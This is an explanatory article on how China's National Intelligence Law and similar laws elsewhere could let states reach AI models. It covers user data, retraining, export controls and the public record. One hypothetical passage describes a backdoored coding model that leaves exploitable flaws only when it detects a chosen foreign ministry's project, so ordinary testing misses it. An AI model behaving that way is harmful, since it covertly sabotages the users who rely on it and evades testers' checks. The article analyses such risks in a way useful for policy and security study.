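# AI models built under legal duties to assist state intelligence work

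## How can a duty to a state reach an AI model?

A duty to assist legally requires a company or person to help intelligence or security agencies on demand. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, amended in 2018, puts such a duty on Chinese organisations and citizens, and several other authoritarian states have comparable laws. Companies subject to the Chinese law now build some of the most widely used AI models in the world. Most of these are large language models, which produce text and computer code by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

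The duty falls on the company and its staff, because a model is not a legal person and has no legal duties. The duty can affect someone using the model in another country only through something the company can do: handing over records, retraining the model, tampering with it, lending out its engineers or limiting a release to its home country.

### The developer, the state and the user abroad

The three parties involved are the developer, the state and the user abroad. The developer trains the model and usually sells access to it, and its government has power over its offices, staff and bank accounts. The state acts through agencies with different jobs. The user, who may be a private person, a firm or a public body, sees only the model's output, and nobody has to tell them when an agency makes a demand.

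The Chinese agency most relevant to this subject is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police, who also investigate computer crime. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and generative AI services, and enforces the rules on what a public chatbot may produce. In September 2026 the head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI, which The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* summarises. Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political and ideological security, and he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI makes software flaws easier to find and exploit. The article shows what worries the ministry, but it is not evidence that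 the ministry has asked a Chinese developer for anything.

The main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), ByteDance and MiniMax. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to American rivals at a lower cost. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen family. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026, but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and ByteDance is the company behind TikTok.

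### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A developer shapes a model at three points, and a government that wanted to influence the model would have to intervene at one of them.

Training begins with a very large collection of text. The model predicts each next piece of that text, and after every error the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result, called a base model, reflects the text it was trained on, so the choice of text matters even at this stage. If nearly every document about an event repeats the official account, the model has little else to learn from.

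Next, in post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights again, so that it learns to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Most of the behaviour that users notice in a model, including its refusals, comes from this stage.

The third point lies outside the model. A company that runs a chatbot can add software that checks the questions going in and the answers coming out, and it can add standing instructions that the user never sees. The software may delete an answer even when the model did not refuse the question.

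Training data and post-training both change a model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies those changes. Filters stay on the company's server. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that 47% of the English answers from Zhipu's GLM, as offered by the French company Mistral, were still refusals or propaganda when the subject was sensitive to Beijing. This is one author's test, and he graded the answers himself.

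### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it. With an open-weight model, that can be anyone with suitable hardware. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that a business can run an open-weight model on its own infrastructure and adapt it to its own tasks, whereas customers of a closed model use it through the developer's app or programming interface (API) and never receive the weights.

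Users of a hosted service send every question to someone else's machine. The operator can keep the questions and can replace the model overnight without telling anyone. When a user downloads a model instead, the developer receives no questions from that copy and cannot change it, so an order that a government issues next year can affect only the next version, not a file that the user saved this year.

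ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese developers who publish a model's weights generally withhold the training data and code. Someone who has the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot look up why it behaves that way, and nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

A common third arrangement falls between these two. A company outside China downloads the weights and sells access to them, so the data go to that company and not to the developer. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service agent and told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved providers based in the United States (Alper, *L'administration Trump envisage d'obliger les entreprises américaines à divulguer leur utilisation*, November 2026). Knowing which model a service uses is therefore not enough to know where a user's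 data go. More than 40 providers were selling one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash around the start of December 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

### How much the world uses Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models went from a minority of downloads to the most downloaded in the world in little more than a year. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Qwen, and American models had 723 million. Hugging Face (2026), whose figures are not limited to those 1,500 models, put the Chinese share at 41% of downloads in the year to March 2026. A Stanford analysis found a share of 17.1% for the year to August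 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. The two analyses may use different methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated systems inflate the total by fetching the same file repeatedly, while a large firm may download a model once and serve millions of people from that copy. Traffic is a closer measure, and the best public source for it is OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to many companies' models. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of requests at about 48% for the week of 5–11 October 2026, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. Chinese models handled about 58% of the text for American companies on the platform in July 2026, three times their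 share in mid-January, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. By about the start of December, DonanımHaber put the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic at roughly two-thirds.

These shares probably overstate the Chinese position in the overall market. OpenRouter suits developers who shop around on price, and in Dong-A Ilbo's comparison, DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents for an amount of input that cost $2 to $4 on the leading American models. The data also exclude use under direct contracts, such as a bank's contract with OpenAI.

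Derivatives, which are models made by adapting other models, have the opposite effect. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese parent, and Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 descendants of Alibaba's Qwen. A derivative can have a new name and be part of a product whose customers have never heard of Alibaba. In November 2026, the US government was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, though Alper could not establish whether the idea was advancing.

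### Five things a state could demand

The five cases below are hypothetical. They show what a demand would look like and which users it could affect, whether or not any law permits it or any agency has made it.

Users' data are the most familiar target, because agencies demanded such data from telephone and internet companies long before chatbots existed. A hosted service collects account details, network addresses, questions and uploaded files. Suppose an engineer at a Norwegian shipyard pastes part of a hull design into a chatbot that runs on servers in China, and an MSS officer asks the developer for everything the account has sent in the past year. The developer could comply without changing the model, and the engineer would not notice. If the shipyard instead ran the model's weights on its own machines, the developer would have no record to hand over.

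A state might instead want to change what the model says. For example, officials might tell a developer that its next model must describe a disputed reef as Chinese territory in every language. A filter would do this for people who use the developer's own app, while post-training would also affect everyone who downloads the model, including a school in Manila that has never dealt with the company. China also has content rules for public AI services, separate from the duty to assist, so a slanted answer alone does not indicate that an intelligence agency was involved.

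A hidden function is behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only under conditions its users do not know. For example, a hypothetical coding model might write sound programs for almost everyone, but leave a small flaw when the surrounding files show that the project belongs to a particular foreign ministry. An intruder who knows about the flaw could then exploit it. Running the model locally gives no protection, because the behaviour is in the weights. Testers can find a slanted answer by asking the obvious question, but they would find this flaw only if they happened to test the conditions that trigger it.

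A company can give technical help without involving its public model. An agency could ask it for a custom version that sorts intercepted messages, or for information about weaknesses in other people's software. In a hypothetical case, a developer's researchers use their model to discover an unknown flaw in a widely used mail server, and the MSS asks them to pass on the details and not tell the manufacturer. The people who run the mail server would be at risk whichever chatbot they use. People who discuss only whether a given model is safe to install can easily overlook this risk.

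The Chinese state has openly begun to build a system for controlling what is released abroad, which sets this route apart from the other four. Hypothetically, it could refuse to license the weights of a new model on which a Brazilian bank had planned to build its software. The bank would then have to stay with an older version or send its data to the developer's own service.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technology. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and architecture of any model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. ChinaTalk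 judged in October that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold but that four, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The licensing rules were still a consultation draft on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists licensing model weights to foreign users among the acts that trigger this duty. On 22 October an account with ties to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed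 registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The draft controls cover putting a covered model on servers abroad, but not access through an app or an API. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the ministry has said it may approve open-source releases automatically, so the effect may be small. But if approvals became slow or selective, foreign users would gradually move from downloaded weights to hosted services, where the state can demand their data. Akin traces the export list to the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. These give the commerce ministry power over foreign releases without relying on the National Intelligence Law or a request from an intelligence agency.

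## What does China's National Intelligence Law require of a company?

China's National Intelligence Law requires a company to assist state intelligence work and keep that work secret. Intelligence agencies may demand "necessary" help from a company, and the police may detain anyone who obstructs the agencies. The company has no procedure for contesting a demand before it complies. The law has no article on software or AI, so whether an agency could use it to order changes to a model depends on how one reads a few general clauses.

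The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The committee amended it in April 2018 in a decision that changed six laws, according to the Chinese text on the Henan provincial government's website. The amended version is still in force and has 32 articles, like the original, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)*.

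### What the articles provide

Under Article 2 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017), intelligence work supplies information for major national decisions and supports the prevention of threats to national security. The interests it protects include the political regime, sovereignty, public welfare and economic development. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, points out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work". Its concept of national security covers almost any political, economic or technological question. Tanner contrasts the law with Executive Order 12333, a basic US authority for intelligence collection, which contains detailed definitions and prohibitions.

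Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any intelligence secrets they know. Article 14 allows agencies doing lawful intelligence work to demand the necessary support, assistance and cooperation from organisations and citizens. Article 14 does not list the kinds of help an agency can demand, or require a court order or written notice.

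An AI company counts as an organisation, although the final law makes this less explicit than a May 2017 draft did. Tanner found that the drafters had removed "enterprises" and social "groups" from the list of those who must assist. He doubted that the change would help companies much, because officials could still approach their staff as individual citizens.

Article 5 lists the three kinds of agency that can use these powers: the state security organs, which include the MSS, and the intelligence branches of the police and the armed forces.

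Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids intelligence officers from exceeding their powers or leaking trade secrets and personal information. But under Article 26 the agencies supervise their own staff, and the law gives no court or other outside body a role in approving the agencies' demands.

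Article 10 lets the agencies use the necessary means to work inside China and abroad. Article 11, on targets, is narrower. It directs them to collect intelligence to prevent, stop or punish acts that harm China's security or interests, where foreigners carry out, instigate or fund those acts, or collude in them with people in China.

The difference between Articles 2 and 11 matters to a foreign user. Article 11 clearly covers a foreign agency's plan to recruit a Chinese official. It does not cover the hull design that the hypothetical Norwegian engineer pasted into a chatbot, unless somebody regards the ship as a threat to China. But the design could easily count as information for a major national decision under Article 2.

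Several other articles could affect an AI company. Article 16 allows officers with the required documents to enter restricted premises, question people and consult or take files. Article 17 allows them to requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and to install their own equipment on the site, provided that they pay for the use and compensate for any losses. Article 12 allows agencies to set up cooperative relationships with organisations and commission work from them, so a company may also help willingly, under an agreement. Article 22 requires the agencies to use science and technology to improve how they sift and analyse information, a task for which language models are well suited.

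### Refusing a demand

No clause in the law gives a person or company the right to refuse. Tanner notes that China's Criminal Procedure Law requires people to answer police questions truthfully, with no right to silence, but he could not tell whether the intelligence law applies the same rule to intelligence inquiries.

Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing lawful intelligence work. An intelligence agency may recommend that an employer discipline the person responsible, and the police or state security organs may issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work.

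The law sets no separate penalty for failing to help. But it does not define obstruction, and Tanner found nothing in it that distinguishes obstruction from a failure to cooperate. A developer that ignored a request would therefore not know whether it had committed an offence until the authorities decided to treat it as one.

A company can report intelligence officers who exceed or abuse their powers. Article 27 gives this right to any individual or organisation, requires the authority that receives the complaint to investigate promptly and report back, and forbids retaliation. Article 31 provides for punishing the officers. In Tanner's reading, though, companies may have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves, and the law sets out no way to suspend an improper demand or sue over it. He also doubts how forcefully a company's Chinese lawyers could contest a demand, since rules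 from 2016 punish lawyers for statements deemed to threaten national security.

The state promises to protect companies that cooperate (Article 7), reward them for important contributions (Article 9) and compensate them for property losses that result from helping (Article 25).

### Laws that overlap with it

An agency that wants an AI company's data has other laws to choose from, and some of them are more specific.

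The Cybersecurity Law is the most directly relevant law for a company that runs a chatbot. Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to the police and national security agencies for lawful work on national security and criminal investigation. "Network operators" include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which fits a company with a hosted model in China. This wording comes from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that includes the amendments in force since 1 January 2026. Commentary on the earlier version cites the same duty as Article 28. None of the penalty clauses in the translation mentions Article 30, although Article 75 allows for prosecution under other laws.

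Article 23 of the same law requires operators to keep logs of network operations and security incidents for at least six months. The logs need not include the text of conversations, but they could help an agency work out who used a service and when.

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). Article 35 requires police and national security organs to go through "strict approval formalities" when they need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and it requires the organisations concerned to cooperate, according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal. Article 48 makes refusal itself an offence, with fines for the company of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000). The law is therefore stricter than the intelligence law for both agencies and companies, because it requires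 more of an agency before it requests data and sets a clear penalty for a company that refuses.

The Counter-Espionage Law gives organisations even less room to refuse in espionage investigations. The 2014 version required them to hand over relevant information honestly and did not allow them to refuse, according to China Justice Observer's summary, and the 2023 revision keeps that rule in Article 32. The revision also broadened the definition of espionage, which now covers illegally obtaining or providing documents, data and other materials related to national security, as well as state secrets, according to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). An AI engineer who told a foreign newspaper about an MSS request might therefore be liable under both this law and the secrecy clauses of the intelligence law, though that is an inference from the two texts.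 The US government's counter-intelligence centre warned American firms in a bulletin (NCSC (2023)) that China's security laws may also compel their Chinese employees to assist intelligence work.

The fourth set of rules concerns flaws in software. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules encourage, but do not require, people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them to the state, and one of the databases the rules recommend belongs to a testing centre run by the MSS. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, traces how flaws reported to the industry ministry reach organisations connected with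 the MSS.

AI developers increasingly fall within these rules because their models can find flaws much faster than people can. The state may learn of a flaw through routine reporting, without a demand from an intelligence officer.

### The dispute over the law's reach

Tanner mainly argues that the intelligence law shifted Chinese security legislation from defence to offence. The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law obliged organisations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the intelligence law obliges them to help China's agencies gather information.

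Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in a Financial Times opinion article that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that national intelligence work must be defensive. Girard (2019), in *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*, quotes him as calling Western fears of Party influence on Chinese companies "overblown", and suspects that his article was part of a wider effort to defend the law in the foreign press. The Shanghai think tank SIIS made a similar complaint in *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (2021), accusing the US Department of Homeland Security of misinterpreting the law through "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions".

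The text partly supports Gu's reading. The targets listed in Article 11 are all foreign-linked threats to China, and Articles 7, 8, 14 and 19 all make intelligence work or the duty to assist subject to the law. But Articles 7 and 14 oblige companies to support intelligence work in general, Article 2 puts information for national decisions ahead of the prevention of threats, and Article 10 expressly allows operations abroad. Nothing in the text limits a company's help to defence, so the wording favours Tanner's reading. The phrase "in accordance with the law" would restrain an agency only if another Chinese law forbade the demand and someone was willing to enforce that law.

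The dispute arose in practice over Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. The Financial Times reported that the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun prepared a 37-page opinion for Huawei in May 2018, which the company submitted to the US telecoms regulator. In it, Zhong Lun stated that the central government could not require a company to install spyware or backdoors in communications equipment. Huawei then had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. Clifford Chance broadly agreed with Zhong Lun, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found that the review carried a disclaimer that readers should not treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also questioned Zhong Lun's independence because the firm's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary.

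Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, called the declaration misleading. He replied that even if it were right about the central government, it would not settle what provincial and local governments might demand. He also said it rested on the assumption that law restrains the Chinese state. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* summarises his reply.

Zhong Lun's claim is hard to prove or refute from the intelligence law's wording alone. No article mentions backdoors or expressly authorises them, but this doesn't prove the claim, because Article 14 covers "necessary" help of any kind. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) contrasts this general duty with the claim that Chinese law gives the government no authority to demand backdoors.

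The parties also disagreed about whether the law applies outside China. Zhong Lun held that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad were outside its jurisdiction, and China's vice-foreign minister, Zhang Yesui, said in 2019 that Beijing asks companies to obey local laws when they operate abroad. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling (2019) concluded that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, though it read an English translation literally, not as a Chinese court would. The question hardly matters for most Chinese AI developers, since their engineers and training systems are in China. It would matter more to a subsidiary in Singapore that kept foreign customers' records on its own servers and gave head office no access.

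In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), Jeremy Daum, founder of the translation site China Law Translate, argues that Article 7 may never have been meant to make people actively gather or share information. He points out that the duty has no enforcement mechanism, because the penalties apply only to obstruction. He adds that the requirement to act in accordance with the law may also require compliance with other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. Even so, he thinks a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the intelligence law requires.

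The law's text supports his point about penalties, although the point is weaker because the law doesn't define "obstruct". Other statutes may protect companies less than they appear to. The Personal Information Protection Law lets companies process data when necessary to meet a legal duty, and an agency could argue that Article 14 creates one.

Daum's broader argument fits AI developers well. The state that may request their help also approves their public chatbots, registers their exports and can investigate their executives. A firm that depends on so many official decisions has reasons to agree to a request even if its lawyers believe it could refuse.

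### Which demands does Article 14 cover?

Requests for users' data fit the law's wording best. An agency that asks a developer for a foreign customer's questions and uploaded files is asking for assistance in the ordinary sense, and its officers may consult or take files under Article 16. The Data Security Law also covers such a request and imposes a fine for refusal. A lawyer who accepted Gu's reading could object that a shipyard's designs have nothing to do with threats to China, but the developer could not raise this objection in court before handing over the files.

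Article 14 also covers technical help. If the MSS wanted engineers to build a private model for sorting intercepted messages, that would be support for intelligence work on any reading, provided the agency could call it necessary. The Cybersecurity Law explicitly mentions "technical support".

In the hypothetical case of a flaw in a foreign mail server, the two-day reporting rule does not apply because the developer did not make the server, and the 2021 rules allow the developer to warn the manufacturer. An order to tell the MSS but not the manufacturer would therefore need another legal basis. Article 14 could require the developer to hand over the details, and Article 7 could require it to stay silent.

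Whether an agency could order a developer to retrain a model depends on the purpose of the order. The work involved does not by itself rule this out, because Article 14 does not limit a company's help to things it already has.

The order to describe a disputed reef as Chinese territory is meant to persuade people, whereas the law describes intelligence work mainly as collecting and using information. An agency could argue that shaping foreign opinion protects territorial integrity, one of the interests in Article 2, but this stretches the text. The agency would also have little reason to try, because China's content rules give the CAC a more direct way to influence what public models produce.

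A hidden function fits the wording better because it would be meant to help an agency get into someone's systems. It could at least be argued that Articles 10 and 14 permit an order to train a coding model to leave flaws for a chosen target, if agencies may use the necessary means abroad and demand the necessary support. However, the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers from installing malicious programs, with fines that can reach 500,000 yuan even when no serious harm follows. Neither law has a clause settling which prevails. The Cybersecurity Law's ban may also do little for a foreign ministry that runs the model on its own machines, because the law governs networks within mainland China.

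Both conclusions about retraining are inferences from the law's general language. No known court ruling or official interpretation has applied Article 14 to training a model, and Tanner warned in 2017 that the authorities might circulate any implementing rules only internally.

The intelligence law is least useful for demanding that a company restrict a release abroad. The law has no licensing system, and a company that withholds its weights is not obviously assisting intelligence work.

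### What is on the public record

The public record contains no authenticated demand to an AI developer under the National Intelligence Law, and no confirmed case of a developer refusing one. It does contain examples of regulatory pressure, military purchases and accusations from the US government, which people often confuse with one another.

The clearest example of pressure over technical information involved Alibaba Cloud. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. The next month China's industry ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too, according to Chinese press reports relayed by Reuters. A regulator imposed this penalty openly, and there is no sign that the MSS or the intelligence law played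 a part. Still, other Chinese companies could see the risk of warning a foreign software maker without also telling the ministry.

Officials have also reportedly tried to influence how a model is trained. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, wrote that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of R1. DeepSeek ran into repeated technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. If the account is accurate, officials relied on persuasion, and the company could go against their wishes when the hardware failed. But a request about chips is industrial policy, so it is little evidence of how the company would respond to an intelligence agency.

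Military purchases are easier to document. Reuters (October 2025) found a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, referred to DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. These tenders show that units wanted systems built on the models, but the developers may not have taken part, since any contractor can download the weights. Reuters had reported in November 2024 that researchers with PLA links built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They did not need Meta's help. If a developer does sell its services to the armed forces, it may be doing so by choice, under an ordinary contract.

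In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and had shared user information with the country's surveillance network. Reuters could not verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. The official described voluntary help, so the claims, even if confirmed, would not show a company acting under the legal duty to assist.

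In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese armed forces against American targets. According to the memo, the company had given the military access to customer data, and its employees had passed on details of previously unknown software flaws. Demands for these two kinds of help are among those the intelligence law covers most clearly. Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense", and the newspaper could not verify them.

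The claims about Zhipu rest on the US Commerce Department's decision to add it to a trade blacklist in January 2025. The department said the company had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department did not identify a project or military customer in its notice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant a contract, joint research or something else. OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu, wrote in June 2025 that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment and that its leaders often met Party officials. Such ties would make cooperation easier to arrange, but they are not evidence that the state has asked Zhipu to help with intelligence work.

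The law's secrecy clauses make it hard to learn how many demands the agencies make, whether they ask for data or for engineering work, and whether any company has persuaded them to drop a request. In 2018, Huawei's defenders maintained that no government had ever asked the company to do intelligence work, as Hoffman and Kania recount. But a company that had complied with a demand would break Article 7 by admitting it, so the denial is poor evidence of whether Huawei had received one.

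A foreign customer cannot solve this problem with a contract. A Chinese supplier may promise to report every government demand for the customer's data, but it would break Chinese law by reporting a secret intelligence demand.

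## Which other states impose similar duties?

Russia, Belarus, Vietnam and Iran all oblige companies to help their security agencies. Most of their laws look narrower on paper than China's because they deal with communications and users' data, but Russia also has a general duty much like Article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law. Democracies compel companies to help too, often in secret. They differ from these states mainly in whether a company can challenge a demand in an independent court and discuss it publicly.

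### Russia

Under a system called SORM, Russian telecoms operators install equipment that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic security agency, connect to their networks remotely. The FSB can then obtain a customer's messages without asking the operator. Russian law requires a court order to intercept content, except for up to 48 hours in urgent cases, but the FSB need not show the order to the operator, so the operator cannot tell whether one exists. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement violated the right to privacy and was particularly prone to abuse.

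Russia's Yarovaya laws of July 2016 widened what companies must keep and hand over. One of them, 374-FZ, amended the information law, 149-FZ, which covers services that receive, transmit or process internet users' messages. These services must store messages for up to six months, give them to the security agencies on request and supply whatever the FSB needs to decode encrypted ones. The register of such services can include far more than messaging apps. BGP Litigation's *Intellectual Property and Technology*, a law firm's guide for clients, lists banks, airlines, clinics and online shops among the businesses that could be added to the register, because their websites let users write to one another or to customer support.

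Telegram, the messaging company, refused to give the FSB its encryption keys in 2017. A Russian court fined it 800,000 roubles (about $14,000), the Supreme Court rejected its challenge, and in April 2018 the authorities began blocking the app, a ban they lifted two years later. Telegram could keep refusing because its management was outside Russia. Yandex, the Russian search company, was more exposed to pressure when the FSB asked for the keys to its email and file-storage services. The newspaper RBC reported in June 2019 that Yandex had not handed them over, and within days the two sides settled on terms that neither has published.

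Russia's law on the FSB goes beyond communications data. Article 15 requires organisations of every kind to assist the service in its duties. Communications companies must also add hardware and software to their systems at the FSB's request, and the FSB may place its own officers in a company if the management agrees. Article 15 would still have to be read broadly to cover an order to change a language model, because its clause on software concerns surveillance of communications.

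Russia's best-known models come from Yandex and Sber, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat. There is no public confirmation that the regulator has registered either company's chatbot under the information law, but a service that receives and processes users' messages appears to fit the law's definition. GigaChat is also part of Max, Russia's national messaging platform, and the law was written to cover messaging. Both companies have published the weights of some of their models, and SORM does not give the FSB access to copies that foreign users run on their own machines.

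Hosted models can change quickly. In August 2025, a pro-war blogger pointed out that GigaChat was recommending news outlets that the Russian authorities label "foreign agents" or "undesirable", and the chatbot soon recommended only state-controlled media, according to Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* (2025). Meduza, one of the outlets GigaChat had recommended, inferred that the developers had intervened. Nothing in its account indicates that the FSB asked them to, and the state-owned bank that develops GigaChat had reason to act without a request.

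In July 2026 Russia's lower house of parliament passed a law, due to take effect on 1 September, that gives the government influence over models themselves. Kommersant's *Интеллектуальные чтения* (2026) describes the two official categories it creates. A Russian company must develop a "sovereign" model at every stage and run it only on infrastructure in Russia, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", and the government may decide where organisations can use only such models. According to Charter 97's *Госдума РФ приняла закон о «суверенном ИИ»* (2026), developers will get the status only after a check on values, and the government has yet to set the procedure for it. The law resembles China's content rules more than a duty to assist, but a model and its data are within the FSB's reach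 if they are kept in Russia.

### Vietnam, Iran and Belarus

Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law applies to Vietnamese and foreign companies that provide online services in the country. Article 26 requires them to give users' information to the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity force when it requests the information in writing for use in an investigation, and to remove prohibited content within 24 hours of a request. No court has to approve either demand. The National Assembly passed a replacement law in December 2025, and it took effect in July 2026. The 2024 Data Law adds a duty to hand over data in emergencies or when national security is under threat, without the consent of the people concerned.

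Vietnam also passed its first general AI law in December 2025. It regulates AI systems according to their risk and is separate from these duties. The duties hardly matter for Viettel, a large developer that builds Vietnamese language models, because it belongs to the Ministry of National Defence.

Iran's Computer Crimes Law of 2009 requires internet providers to keep traffic data for at least six months and hosting companies to keep stored content for at least 15 days. The criminal procedure code allows interception in security cases with a senior judge's approval. In practice, the authorities may rely less on individual requests than these rules suggest. In October 2022 The Intercept published leaked documents about SIAM, a system that lets Iran's telecoms regulator look up mobile customers' data and slow down their connections remotely. The documents concern mobile networks and are not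 evidence about any AI model.

Belarus has its own version of SORM, which Amnesty International reported in 2016 gave the authorities direct access to communications. Presidential Edict No. 368 of October 2022 also requires website owners to give the KGB and other investigating agencies remote access to their user databases. A prosecutor, not a judge, approves covert surveillance.

There is little evidence that Vietnam, Iran and Belarus have tried to shape models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) lists all three, along with Russia and Thailand, among the countries where others have reported state intervention or attempts to build models that follow the government's political agenda. It gives no details for any of the five. It also cites pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to remove instructions about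 diversity from their models.

### Democracies also compel companies

American, British and Australian companies also face compulsory demands, so singling out these states is open to objection. Three laws show how far those demands can go.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government order communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. This paragraph describes the law as renewed in April 2024, when Congress extended it for two years. Foreign intelligence includes information about another country that relates to US defence or foreign affairs, so the hypothetical Norwegian engineer's hull design might qualify if the engineer pasted it into an American chatbot.

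Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closest to letting officials order changes to a model. They can demand technical help, including installing software, modifying a service, and concealing that this has been done. They may not require a "systemic weakness", one that affects a whole class of technology. But the definition excludes weaknesses aimed at a particular person's technology, so a hidden function that affected only one target might escape the ban, though no known case has tested this.

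| Law | Who may make the demand | What it can cover | Must a court approve? | Can the company contest or disclose it? | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | State security, police and military intelligence | Any "necessary" help | No | Can complain, but not suspend the demand; secret | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction; possible prosecution |
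| Russia: FSB law, SORM rules, information law | FSB and other security agencies | Network access, stored messages, decryption, added software | Yes for content, but the company need not see the order | Can sue in Russian courts; must keep methods secret | Fines, then blocking |
| Vietnam: Cybersecurity Law (2018 text) | Ministry of Public Security | Users' information, removal of content | No | Article 26 sets out no appeal | Administrative or criminal penalties under other laws |
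| Iran: Computer Crimes Law, procedure code | Judicial authorities | Traffic data, stored content, interception | A senior judge for interception | Unclear | Jail or a fine for ignoring an order to preserve data |
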